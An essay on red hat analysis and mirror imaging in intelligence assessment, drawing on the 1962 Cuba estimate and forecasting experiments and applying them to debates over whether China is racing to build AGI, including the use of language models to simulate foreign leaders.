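# Red Hat Analysis and Mirror Imaging in Judging Rival AI States and Companies

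## Mirror imaging and the steps of a red hat analysis

Intelligence analysts use red hat analysis to predict what a rival will do. People who know the rival well work out how it would see and respond to a particular situation, given its own culture and circumstances. This counters mirror imaging, the habit of assuming that other people think the way we do. Red hat analysis is one of the structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures that show an analyst's reasoning so that others can check it.

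An American analyst may have to judge whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ between countries and companies. Direct evidence of what Chinese leaders have decided is scarce, so the analyst may turn to the easier question of what the US government would do in China's position. A US government that expected AGI to bring lasting military superiority would probably race to build it and keep quiet about the effort, so the analyst concludes that China is racing. That conclusion could be right, and specialists on China disagree about it, but the argument for it contains almost no information about China. It assumes that Chinese leaders expect the same things from AGI, want it for the same reasons and mean the same thing by the term.

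*A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's 2009 manual of structured techniques, describes mirror imaging as attributing one's own motives, values or understanding of an issue to a foreign actor. A mistaken assumption about the actor's understanding is the easiest to overlook, because an analyst who knows that a foreign leader wants different things can still assume that the leader has the same facts as the analyst and interprets them the same way.

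Mirror-image perceptions, despite the similar name, are the matching hostile views that two rivals hold of each other. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked with ordinary people there. In a 1961 article he reported that their picture of the United States closely matched the American picture of them, with each side seeing the other's government as an aggressor that could not be trusted. Mirror imaging is an error that one analyst makes about one target. It can have the opposite effect from these hostile views, which exaggerate the difference between the rivals, because it makes the target seem too much like us.

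### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

In 1962, reports from Cuba showed a steep rise in Soviet military deliveries, and US intelligence agencies had to judge their purpose. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the agencies' joint estimate of September 19, concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The analysts accepted that medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they judged such a move "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and less likely than a submarine base. They believed Soviet leaders recognised that an offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene. On October 14, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

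Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office responsible for such estimates, defended this one two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He argued partly from the evidence. More than a thousand reports from human sources came out of Cuba in the six months before the photographs, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that might relate to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made analysts stop, but none of them had arrived by September 19. Aerial photographs taken in September also kept showing that observers on the ground were wrong.

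Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from past behaviour. Soviet leaders had moved cautiously through earlier Cold War crises, and the analysts estimated that Moscow must be aware of how furious Americans were about a Communist government in Cuba. They asked whether such a leadership would run so large a risk, especially in Cuba. Kent recalled that the pattern of Soviet foreign policy "shouted out its negative."

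Kent mainly argued that the analysts had read the United States correctly and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had not. The United States reacted much as the analysts expected, and by October 28 the Soviets clearly knew they had misjudged. The estimate went wrong, Kent wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", and he thought no method could be expected to predict exactly when an enemy will choose badly. Research staff at the CIA (1964) took a similar view of the Soviet side, calling the conception of the missile venture "radically defective". They tried to work out why Khrushchev had believed, at least until September, that the United States would very probably acquiesce.

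I would take this as a real limit on any attempt to think as an adversary thinks.

A model of a competent adversary will predict competent decisions and miss the adversary's blunders, which are often what the opposing side most needs warning of.

But Kent's defence does not fully clear the estimate. Smith (2007) replied in *The Perils of Analysis* that Kent and his colleagues seem never to have examined their picture of the Soviet decision-maker, which was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. Nobody checked whether Moscow grasped how angry Americans were about Castro. Under the CIA's later definition, this is the third sort of mirror imaging, because the analysts assumed that Khrushchev understood American politics as they did. Kent came close to this point himself when he wondered whether Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in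 Washington, had reported the American mood accurately but Moscow had given the report little attention because it did not come from a clandestine operation. An analyst who had asked in September what Khrushchev was hearing about the United States, and from whom, might at least have noticed the assumption.

Accounts differ on what Khrushchev was thinking. Kent guessed that he saw American resolve softening after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, the Berlin Wall and setbacks in Laos. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, feared an invasion of Cuba, and calculated that working missiles would stop the Americans from acting once they found out. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst and teacher, pointed to politics in Moscow in an essay on analytic failure, reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). Khrushchev's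 military wanted to reduce the huge American lead in nuclear weapons, and a crash production programme might have destabilised the Soviet economy. By Davis's account, Khrushchev thought that refusing his own generals endangered his hold on power more than ignoring American warnings did.

Many of the analysts who got this wrong had spent years studying how Soviet leaders behaved, so the charge of mirror imaging annoyed them. Davis thought their expertise was good enough most of the time. When it wasn't, he argued, they assumed Soviet leaders would do whatever made sense to an American-trained rationalist.

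John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, read the situation differently at the time. According to Smith, he told a White House group on August 10 that he expected the Soviets to take the risk. McCone wrote in a memorandum of October 31, 1962, that he had also questioned whether anyone could draw a clear line between defensive and offensive preparations. However, one correct prediction is little evidence that his method was sound, and some participants later wrote that his arguments had not been convincing.

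Mirror imaging can distort estimates of capability as well as intention. In *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, published in The Strategy Bridge, Kyle Balzer blames it for the inflated forecasts of the 1950s. In 1955 American estimators expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1957 they expected it to have as many as 1,000 long-range missiles by mid-1961, but neither forecast came true. The estimators had assumed that the Soviet Union would want a bomber fleet like the American one, despite its inexperience with long-range bombing. They had also extrapolated from American industry to predict that it would produce 500 missiles a year. Soviet planners remembered the German invasion of 1941 and worried more about Central Europe. Until the early 1960s they spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces, and given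 a weak economy, they settled on about 200 intercontinental missiles as an adequate deterrent.

### Heuer and Pherson's procedure

Smith concluded from the Cuban case that knowing about mental traps does not keep analysts out of them, and that they also need structured techniques. According to RAND, US agencies had made little effort to find out whether such techniques improve analysis. The standard handbook is *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, by Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer who wrote on the psychology of analysis, and Randolph Pherson. The first edition (Heuer and Pherson, 2010) covered fifty techniques, and the third (Heuer and Pherson, 2021) covers sixty-six. Red hat analysis, as described in the first edition, takes only a few steps.

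The organiser first gathers experts who have in-depth knowledge of the target's operating environment and of the senior decision-maker's personality, motives and style of thinking. Where possible, the group should include people who know the adversary's culture well and who speak the language, share the ethnic background or have lived in the region for a long time. Heuer and Pherson warn that the technique is of limited value without real cultural understanding, because people who lack it will see their own view of the situation as the only reasonable one.

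The organiser then gives the group a stimulus, a specific event or situation to which the adversary must respond. For example, if the stimulus is "an American company announces that it has built AGI", the experts can argue about what the adversary's leader would decide to do. A topic such as "What does China want from AI?" is too broad because it gives an imagined leader nothing to decide.

The next step is to pose the question. Heuer and Pherson rule out "What would you do if you were in their shoes?" An analyst can answer that while still relying on an American education, career and information. The experts should instead ask how "this person or group in that particular culture and circumstance" would probably think and act. Once in the role, they can ask the questions a leader would face: what do my supporters expect of me, do I have to decide this now, what happens if I am wrong, how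 will the United States respond? An analyst watching from outside may never ask whether the leader has to decide now, since forecasters tend to presume that there will be a decision to forecast.

If the target is a group or organisation, Heuer and Pherson suggest role playing, in which several people take the parts of the different players and interact with one another. One risk of role playing is that when everyone agrees the participants played their roles well, they tend to treat the outcome as a forecast of real events.

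When analysts present the result, they describe the alternatives they considered and explain why they think the adversary would choose one of them. They can also use less conventional forms, including an invented conversation in which the leader and advisers discuss the problem in the first person, and a draft of a document the adversary might produce, such as a set of military orders or a policy paper. Writing an order requires more precision than writing a summary, because the analysts have to specify who does what.

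Heuer and Pherson expect red hat analysis to work best when one identifiable person has the authority to decide, or when the target is a small, cohesive group such as a terrorist cell. They expect it to be less accurate when a legislature constrains the decision or conflicting interests influence it. Kent, however, thought foreign leaders were predictable partly because they had to consult advisers, respect their country's traditional interests and inform themselves, which limited their choices and kept them from deciding capriciously. Khrushchev in 1962 seems to be a good target by Heuer and Pherson's criterion, yet his decision surprised analysts. Perhaps a single ruler is easier to impersonate, but a ruler constrained by institutions is less likely to act rashly. An analyst would want to know which effect matters more in a given case.

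They also warn about the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. People attribute their own behaviour almost entirely to the situation. Analysts make the error most easily when they already believe the actor is malevolent and know little about the pressures on it. For example, an American might read Chinese military spending on AI as proof of ambition, but American spending as a response to China. Trying too hard to avoid mirror imaging could encourage this mistake, since an analyst determined to find the adversary different may conclude too readily that it is malevolent. Heuer warned in an earlier book that when a foreign leader's behaviour looks irrational, the analyst has often projected American values onto the leader and missed the logic of the situation as the leader saw it.

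### Red team analysis in the CIA primer

The nearest counterpart in the CIA's primer is red team analysis, which is unrelated to the "red teaming" in which AI companies probe their own models for dangerous behaviour. It has the same aim as a red hat analysis and also needs people who know the culture from the inside. A manager sets up a team separate from the analysts who normally cover the subject, and its members work as though they lived in the target's world. Heuer and Pherson say the difference is that any analyst who has the necessary cultural expertise, or can get it, may run a red hat analysis.

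The red team begins with first-person questions, such as "How would I perceive incoming information?" and "Whose opinion would I seek?" It then writes papers as the adversary, often as memos to or from the leader, to unsettle the reader's idea of how the adversary thinks. These papers leave out the caveats usual in intelligence writing and do not claim to represent a consensus among analysts. A reader who mistook one for an ordinary assessment would therefore trust it far too much, and a vivid memo in a dictator's voice makes that mistake more likely.

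Kent dismissed the idea. He described an intelligence service that recruited former Communists for a mock Kremlin staff. They soon became skilled dialecticians and gave every Soviet problem an impeccable Marxist solution, but Kent wrote that Stalin or Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day" to these solutions. The team had learned the adversary's doctrine but knew too little about the men in charge. That failure explains why both sets of instructions ask for knowledge of the decision-maker's personality as well as the culture, though one failed exercise does not discredit the method.

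### The adversary intentions matrix

A red hat session depends heavily on who takes part. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's manual, offers a worksheet that a single analyst can normally finish in under an hour. The worksheet has one row for each option open to the adversary and six fixed columns.

The first column lists the options that would seem reasonable to the adversary. The second gives the adversary's objective in choosing each one, the third its benefits and the fourth its risks, all from the adversary's point of view. In the fifth column, implications, the analyst writes what the option would mean for the adversary, then a slash, then what it would mean from the analyst's own point of view. The sixth column, indications, is written only from the analyst's point of view and lists the observable signs that the adversary has chosen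 that option, so that collectors know what to look for. The agency suggests red for the adversary's entries and blue for the analyst's, which makes it easy to see where the two points of view have been mixed.

The table below illustrates the matrix by applying it to Cuba in 1962. It relies on hindsight, and no analyst produced it at the time.

| Soviet option | Objective | Benefits | Risks | Implications (Soviet / US) | Indications |
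|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send defensive weapons only | Deter an invasion of Cuba | Protects Castro with little danger of war | The US invades anyway; the generals still demand an answer to the US nuclear lead | Castro is safer, but a costly arms programme looms / Castro grows bolder in Latin America | Air-defence and coastal weapons, nothing of longer range |
| Send medium-range missiles | Deter an invasion and narrow the US nuclear lead | Cheaper than a crash programme at home | The US finds the missiles early and attacks | A stronger position if Washington acquiesces / a direct threat and a crisis | Launch-site construction; sightings of unusually large missiles |

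The agency insists that the analyst complete each column for every option before starting the next, and says this is how the technique reduces bias. It doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that the analyst has to compare the options on one point at a time. An analyst who completes a row at a time builds a full story for each option, and will give a favourite large benefits and mild risks. In the Cuban case, an analyst filling in the risks column has to ask what Khrushchev stood to lose by sending defensive weapons alone. Kent's account dwells on the dangers of sending missiles, but if Davis is right, Khrushchev was moved by the danger of not sending them.

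The matrix is fast, but its fixed criteria may be less relevant to the problem than criteria the analyst develops specifically for it. The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore recommends weighted ranking, a more detailed method, when time allows. The analyst also needs to know the adversary's motives and likely options before starting the matrix. Analysts sometimes think of new options while filling in the cells, but any option they miss is left out of the matrix, and nobody will watch for signs of it.

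## Tests of whether taking the adversary's view improves forecasts

Red hat analysis assumes that people predict a rival better when they take the rival's point of view. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested a simplified version of this idea in *Role thinking*, asking people to forecast the decisions in nine real conflicts by considering how each party would see the situation. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of students who acted out the same conflicts, with different people playing the different parties, reached the real decision 60% of the time.

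Green and Armstrong distinguish role thinking, in which a person reasons alone about the adversary's view, from simulated interaction, in which people act out the roles. The difference matters because a red hat analysis can use either method.

### Imagining a role and playing one

*Role Thinking* (2014), a blog review of the study, describes both procedures. For role thinking, 27 naval postgraduates made 101 forecasts and 103 students of organisational behaviour made 107. The naval students, who had experience of conflicts over pay and takeovers, counted as the experts. Participants read about the conflict and every role in it, predicted which of three to six listed decisions each party would prefer, and judged how likely that decision was to happen.

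In the simulated interactions, players received information only about their own role. They wore name badges, stayed in character and met the other players as often as they liked until they reached a decision, which the researchers counted as the forecast. These forecasts were more accurate than those from role thinking in all nine conflicts.

Role thinking was also about as accurate as unaided judgment. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, had already collected forecasts for eight conflicts without telling people how to make them. Specialists got 32% of the forecasts right and students got 29%.

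The nine conflicts in the 2011 paper seem to be these eight and one more. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) used the same eight to compare students with game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
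|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players want more of the revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker tries to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telecoms company attempts a hostile takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee resists the downgrading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
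| Iraq and Syria prepare for war over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Simulated interaction came out ahead in all eight rows. If it were no better than asking game theorists, that would happen by chance only about once in 256 tries. Few people expected this result. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulated interaction.

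The water dispute looks most like an intelligence problem. In 1975 Syria had dammed the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, and Iraq depended almost completely on the river. Both countries were massing troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them to talks. The players had to decide whether Iraq would declare war, whether it would bomb the dam, or whether Syria would release more water voluntarily. Nine of the ten simulations matched what happened, although the players were students and Green had disguised the countries' names.

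A single simulation is still unreliable, as the artists' dispute shows. Green did better by combining the results of all the simulations of each conflict, which gave the right answer for seven of the eight conflicts. An agency copying the method would therefore need to simulate the same conflict perhaps ten times, with new players each time.

Green and Armstrong suggest that acting out a conflict helps when thinking about it doesn't because conflicts are too complex for people to think through realistically. The parties act and react many times, they change as they do so, and people on the same side may disagree. Forecasters also tend to treat their best guess about an early stage as if it were certain. Suppose a prediction depends on four steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the previous one does. The whole sequence has only about a 24% chance, but someone who treats each step as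 settled will be far more confident. In a simulation, nobody has to guess the other side's reply, because another person gives it.

Simulation may also help because players have less information than role thinkers. A role thinker has read every party's role and must try to forget what one party would not know about another, while a player never knew it. Simulation could therefore protect against the kind of mirror imaging that hurt the Cuba estimate. But the experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show which change produced the improvement.

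The two methods also differed in the number of people involved. According to the 2014 review, individuals made the role-thinking forecasts, while groups made the simulated ones. Green and Armstrong assumed that groups doing role thinking would perform about as badly as individuals, since both role thinking and unaided judgment were close to chance. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test group role thinking, which is what experts do when they discuss a leader's next move together.

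### Whether expertise on the target would help

The 31% figure does not measure the accuracy of red hat analysis as Heuer and Pherson describe it, because they require people who know the adversary's culture and the decision-maker's personality. Green hid the parties' identities so that nobody could look up or remember the outcome, but this also meant that a specialist on Syrian politics, for example, could not have used that expertise. The naval postgraduates were experts on certain kinds of conflict, which did not require them to know the people in a particular one.

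The results show that telling people to consider the other side's view does little by itself to improve their forecasts. Any advantage of a red hat analysis would have to come from what the participants know or how they interact.

General expertise didn't help much either. In the 2004 study, Green and Armstrong matched some experts to conflicts in their field, such as industrial relations specialists to employer-employee disputes. Experts with less than five years' experience of managing conflicts made correct forecasts 36% of the time, against 29% for those with more. These results give no sign that experience helps, though the samples were too small to establish that it hurts.

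Experts forecast better when they had to compare a conflict with past ones in a structured way. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar they were, and matched their outcomes to the possible decisions. Their forecasts were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That 60% is as accurate as simulated interaction, and a small team could use structured analogies in much less time. The method can fail when leaders break with precedent, as Khrushchev did in 1962.

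Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. This suggests having people who know the adversary well play its leaders, while others play the United States. If students who don't know which country they are playing can reach 60%, such a group might do better. It might also do worse, since specialists can bring a fixed idea of how the adversary behaves.

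### What intelligence agencies have measured

Intelligence agencies are well placed to test whether taking the adversary's view improves forecasts, because they have specialists and real questions, and they often learn the answers eventually. For RAND's 2016 review, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014. None of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how often analysts used structured techniques or how the techniques affected the quality of their work.

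The reviewers also read 63 intelligence papers as a pilot study: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, and a mixed set of 20 from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. These 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others were based on the assumption that current trends would continue.

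This is weak evidence for the techniques, because a paper built around several scenarios will consider several outcomes almost by definition, and the reviewers did not check which papers turned out to be right. They offered the pilot to illustrate how a larger review might work.

None of the 18 papers used a technique labelled red hat or red team analysis. One presented scenarios from a foreign government's viewpoint, and the reviewers thought this helped to anticipate how that government might react. But they could not tell from the text whether the agencies had reports that the government was considering those scenarios or whether analysts had imagined them. Policymakers would need to know, because the two cases justify very different responses.

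Experiments on other structured techniques have given mixed results. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved the accuracy of military analysts in one experiment and had little effect in another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not as predictions. That defence applies less well to red hat analysis, which ends with a judgment about what the adversary will probably do.

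The reviewers recommend comparing analysts who use a technique with a control group who don't, under realistic conditions. For red hat analysis, researchers could give China specialists a list of decisions Beijing will have to make within a year. Half the specialists would forecast the decisions directly, and half would do so after a red hat session. People without knowledge of China would be split into two groups in the same way. The results would show whether the session improves forecasts, and whether it helps only people who know the country.

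Until someone runs such a test, analysts can at least avoid relying on a single picture of the adversary. *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (Davis, 2016) describes three decades of RAND's work modeling how Soviet leaders, Saddam Hussein, Kim Jong Il and the leaders of al Qaeda reasoned. Best estimates of an adversary's thinking have often been wrong, so Davis recommends building alternative models and choosing a strategy that does not depend on any one of them being right. Davis reports that the models gave useful insights, which is a more modest claim than that they improved forecasts. Still, a second model in 1962, of a Khrushchev who knew less about American opinion, would have led analysts to take the possibility of missiles in Cuba more seriously.

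### When perspective taking increases suspicion

The students in these experiments had no stake in the conflicts they studied. Perspective taking may achieve something different for an American official thinking about China, who does have a stake. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a "perspective paradox" in which competition makes it more important to understand a rival accurately but also strengthens the biases that make this difficult.

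Some of the evidence comes from studies of negotiation. American negotiators often assume that the other side's interests oppose their own on nearly every point. Researchers found that this assumption made them judge those interests less accurately and seek less information about them, while they overestimated how well they understood the issues. These errors are a problem for analysts, who have little reason to look for evidence about a rival that already seems familiar.

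Asking negotiators to take the other side's perspective has mixed effects. Abbe cites a meta-analysis in which perspective taking generally helped the person doing it, but benefited both sides only when they saw the task as collaborative. In other cases, it made negotiators more self-interested by drawing attention to what the parties disagreed on.

Military rivals also face the security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect itself and the other sees this as preparation for an attack. Taking the rival's perspective might reveal that the rival is afraid, but Abbe warns that it can make matters worse when people already feel threatened. In parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics, the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek found that perspective taking can backfire under perceived threat. One likely reason is that people can only imagine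 the rival they already believe in. Someone who thinks Chinese leaders are hostile and then imagines being one will come up with hostile plans, and working them out in detail will make them seem more real.

These findings concern suspicion rather than error, and if a rival really is hostile, greater suspicion makes a forecast better. The survey respondents were also members of the public, not trained analysts who have to defend their reasoning to colleagues. I think the organiser of a red hat session should record what participants believe about the adversary's intentions before they start. If they end up more certain without having learned anything new, the organiser should distrust the change.

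Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, though American views may be growing more negative too. An American who assumes distrust is equal on both sides will underestimate how threatening American actions look from Beijing.

The evidence that Americans are especially prone to mirror imaging is mixed. In one laboratory task, participants followed instructions from a person who could see only some of the objects in front of them. American students failed to take full account of that person's view in 24% of trials, while Chinese students almost never made the mistake. But a study using a similar task found similar biases in British and Taiwanese participants. Working out which objects another person can see is also very different from working out what a government wants.

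Projecting one's own views onto others sometimes makes judgments of them more accurate. In one experiment, American and British students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students' values were, though those values were close to their own. American adults judged Chinese values more accurately after researchers prompted them to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student. An analyst trying hard to avoid mirror imaging could easily make the students' mistake and overestimate how much a rival differs.

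Abbe's remedy is perspective seeking, which means gathering evidence of how the other side sees things, using it to test one's assumptions, and changing one's mind where necessary. Abbe recommends more training in languages and culture, and recruiting people with bicultural backgrounds, who have practice in switching between points of view. The US Army's red-teaming course, which ran until 2020, taught a simple exercise that can show where evidence is missing. Participants write down how we see ourselves, how we see them, how they see us and how they see themselves. An analyst might have sources for the first two, for example, but only guesses for the others.

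Perspective seeking is harder when a government conceals its deliberations, and a government that knows others read its statements can write them to mislead. But unlike imagining the adversary's view, perspective seeking relies on evidence that can contradict the analyst.

### Language models as foreign leaders

In January 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had developed a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. A language model can play the same leader hundreds of times, and several copies can play the parties to a conflict, so repeating simulations like Green's would cost very little.

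However, a model could introduce its own form of mirror imaging. It learns how a leader thinks from text, and outsiders write much of the English-language text about closed governments. When asked to speak as the leader of one, the model may repeat the views of foreign journalists and academics in the first person. An analyst who has read the same authors will find the answer convincing because it is familiar, whether or not it reflects the leader's thinking. Training the model on the leader's own speeches would only partly solve this, because leaders choose their public words for an audience. A model trained on those speeches could end up like Kent's mock Kremlin staff.

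AI companies train their models to give sensible, well-informed answers, so a model could also portray a foreign leader as more sensible and better informed than the real one. It would then tend to fail to predict blunders like Khrushchev's.

Having models play against each other may not reproduce the benefits of simulated interaction. An organiser can give each copy only the information its role would have, as Green did with the students. But copies of one model share the same background knowledge and habits of reasoning, so each may understand the other better than real rivals would. Using different models for different parties might reduce the problem, though models trained on similar text will still have much in common.

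Researchers could use Green's method to test whether the model forecasts better when it impersonates a leader. They could choose conflicts that ended after the model's training data did, so that the data does not include the outcomes, and have the model forecast the decisions both as an ordinary forecaster and in the role of each leader. If it is no more accurate in the leaders' roles, analysts have no reason to prefer impersonation to a plain forecast.

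## Estimating the Chinese state's intentions on advanced AI

Specialists who read the same Chinese plans and speeches disagree about whether Beijing is racing the United States to AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that the sudden success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, confirmed such a race, and describes AGI as a goal that Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government share. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued the opposite in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that American companies are racing one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation.

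If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, Americans who see a race are projecting their own aims onto a government that cares more about spreading AI through its economy. Those aims may not be the US government's, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the Trump administration was fairly sceptical about AGI, while the chief executives of American AI companies predicted it within a few years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how concern about AGI spread among Biden administration officials after the release of ChatGPT. Even if the belief in a race started in Silicon Valley, that would not show that it is wrong about China.

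### The evidence on each side

The newsletter ChinaTalk staged the dispute in early 2025 as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing, and a Skeptic. Much of the debate concerns the phrase 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or just general-purpose AI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, used the phrase in spring 2023 when it called for developing the technology. The Skeptic notes that party media usually clarify such announcements, and that *People's Daily* soon explained the phrase as AI that can do many kinds of task. The Believer finds it hard to imagine that leaders discussed the phrase without considering human-level AI, since people in the field were talking about little else.

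The Skeptic also cites funding as evidence. China's industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, but the projects it described called for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, and it listed AGI alongside the metaverse. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan for AI over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, against the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American data-centre project, and the Chinese money must also cover fields such as robotics and biomanufacturing.

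The Believer blames US export controls for the lack of larger Chinese data centres. According to the Skeptic, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went to many small sites that often underuse them. The Skeptic argues that if anyone with power believed AGI was close, they would have brought the chips together.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and I think that was fair given the evidence in early 2025. However, the argument about chips contains some mirror imaging, because it rests on the assumption that a Chinese race to AGI would look like the American one.

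*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a ChinaTalk article by Zilan Qian, explains why a Chinese race to build advanced AI might not look like the American one. American laboratories expect AI that writes code to build better AI, which makes computing power decisive. Many leading Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence has to learn by acting in the physical world, and local governments have paid for camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks. Mirror imaging can lead an analyst to see a race that isn't happening, but it could also cause one who watches only for giant data centres to miss a Chinese race of this kind.

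Comparing budgets has a similar weakness. Low spending may mean that a government doesn't want AGI much, or that it can't afford more.

None of these writers carried out a red hat analysis. ChinaTalk invented two speakers, but they argue about China as outsiders, not as Chinese officials. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite policies and the opinions of Chinese advisers. Qian quotes Chinese scientists and executives at length to work out what they mean by AGI, which is perspective seeking in Abbe's sense.

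*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that the United States worries too much about having the best model and too little about putting AI to use. Klaassen and McDonald wrote it for a series run by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and modelled on the CIA's Red Cell, a unit created after the September 11 attacks to challenge analysts' assumptions. They report that China has 18 fully automated port terminals, that DeepSeek has spread to 260 hospitals, and that 72% of people in China trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. This is evidence of what China does, but Klaassen and McDonald still picture the two countries in a race and don't ask whether Chinese leaders see automated ports as a way to beat America or as a solution to problems at home.

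*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, comes somewhat closer to imagining the Chinese view. It interprets Chinese policy through four "lenses" and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mix of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but Chinese developers do not organise their work around it as Silicon Valley does. The paper also speculates about the choices each government would face as AGI approached, and recommends that Washington rehearse ways to stop China from developing AGI and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese officials can read these recommendations, and a red hat team could usefully consider how those officials would interpret them.

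### Silence, concealment and sudden change

Sceptics rely heavily on what Chinese leaders have not said or done. One reply is that a government trailing in the contest has good reason to play it down. When Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", ChinaTalk's Believer dismissed the promise as diplomatic talk meant to avoid alarming Washington.

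Chinese leaders may say little about AGI because they are hiding a race to build it, or because they aren't very interested in it, so their silence is weak evidence either way. An analyst who counts both silence and boasting as signs of a race is no longer testing whether there is one. Large data centres and chip purchases are harder to hide than intentions, so they deserve more weight, as long as the analyst remembers that a Chinese programme may need a different mix of equipment.

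Qian gives a less sinister explanation for some of the silence. Chinese laboratories are automating their own programming because it is useful, and they have no particular reason to describe this in American terms. They could make progress towards what Americans call AGI without announcing or hiding it.

Policy could also change quickly. ChinaTalk called its verdict a snapshot and said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began to centralise resources while changing their tone in public.

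Analysts can also exaggerate how different China is, and Abbe has evidence that people sometimes make this mistake about rivals. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the party pursues deployment and frontier research together rather than putting applications first. In Johnson's account, deploying AI brings commercial value and political legitimacy, while frontier research makes China self-reliant and opens a path to AGI. Local governments began AGI pilot schemes in 2020, three years before the Politburo used the term. CSET also denies that China has played down AGI, though it accepts that China is ahead in spreading AI through society. Americans, too, want both better models and wider use of them.

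### Official plans and the 2026 talks

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian points out that the plan uses a separate term for general-purpose models, which makes it difficult to keep reading the disputed Chinese phrase as "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 still prioritises concrete deployment targets. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested in AGI but does not expect it within a few years or organise policy around it.

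In the Cuban case, analysts failed to ask what Khrushchev was hearing about the United States, and from whom. The same question about Xi Jinping and AGI has a partial answer. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session that Xi chaired. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI would have to cope with physical surroundings and people as well as process data. If Xi accepts that view, news of an American model that writes excellent code may worry him less than Americans expect.

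The talks between the two governments provide more evidence of China's intentions. Researchers at Fudan University trace them to a November 2023 agreement between the two presidents and a first round in Geneva in May 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

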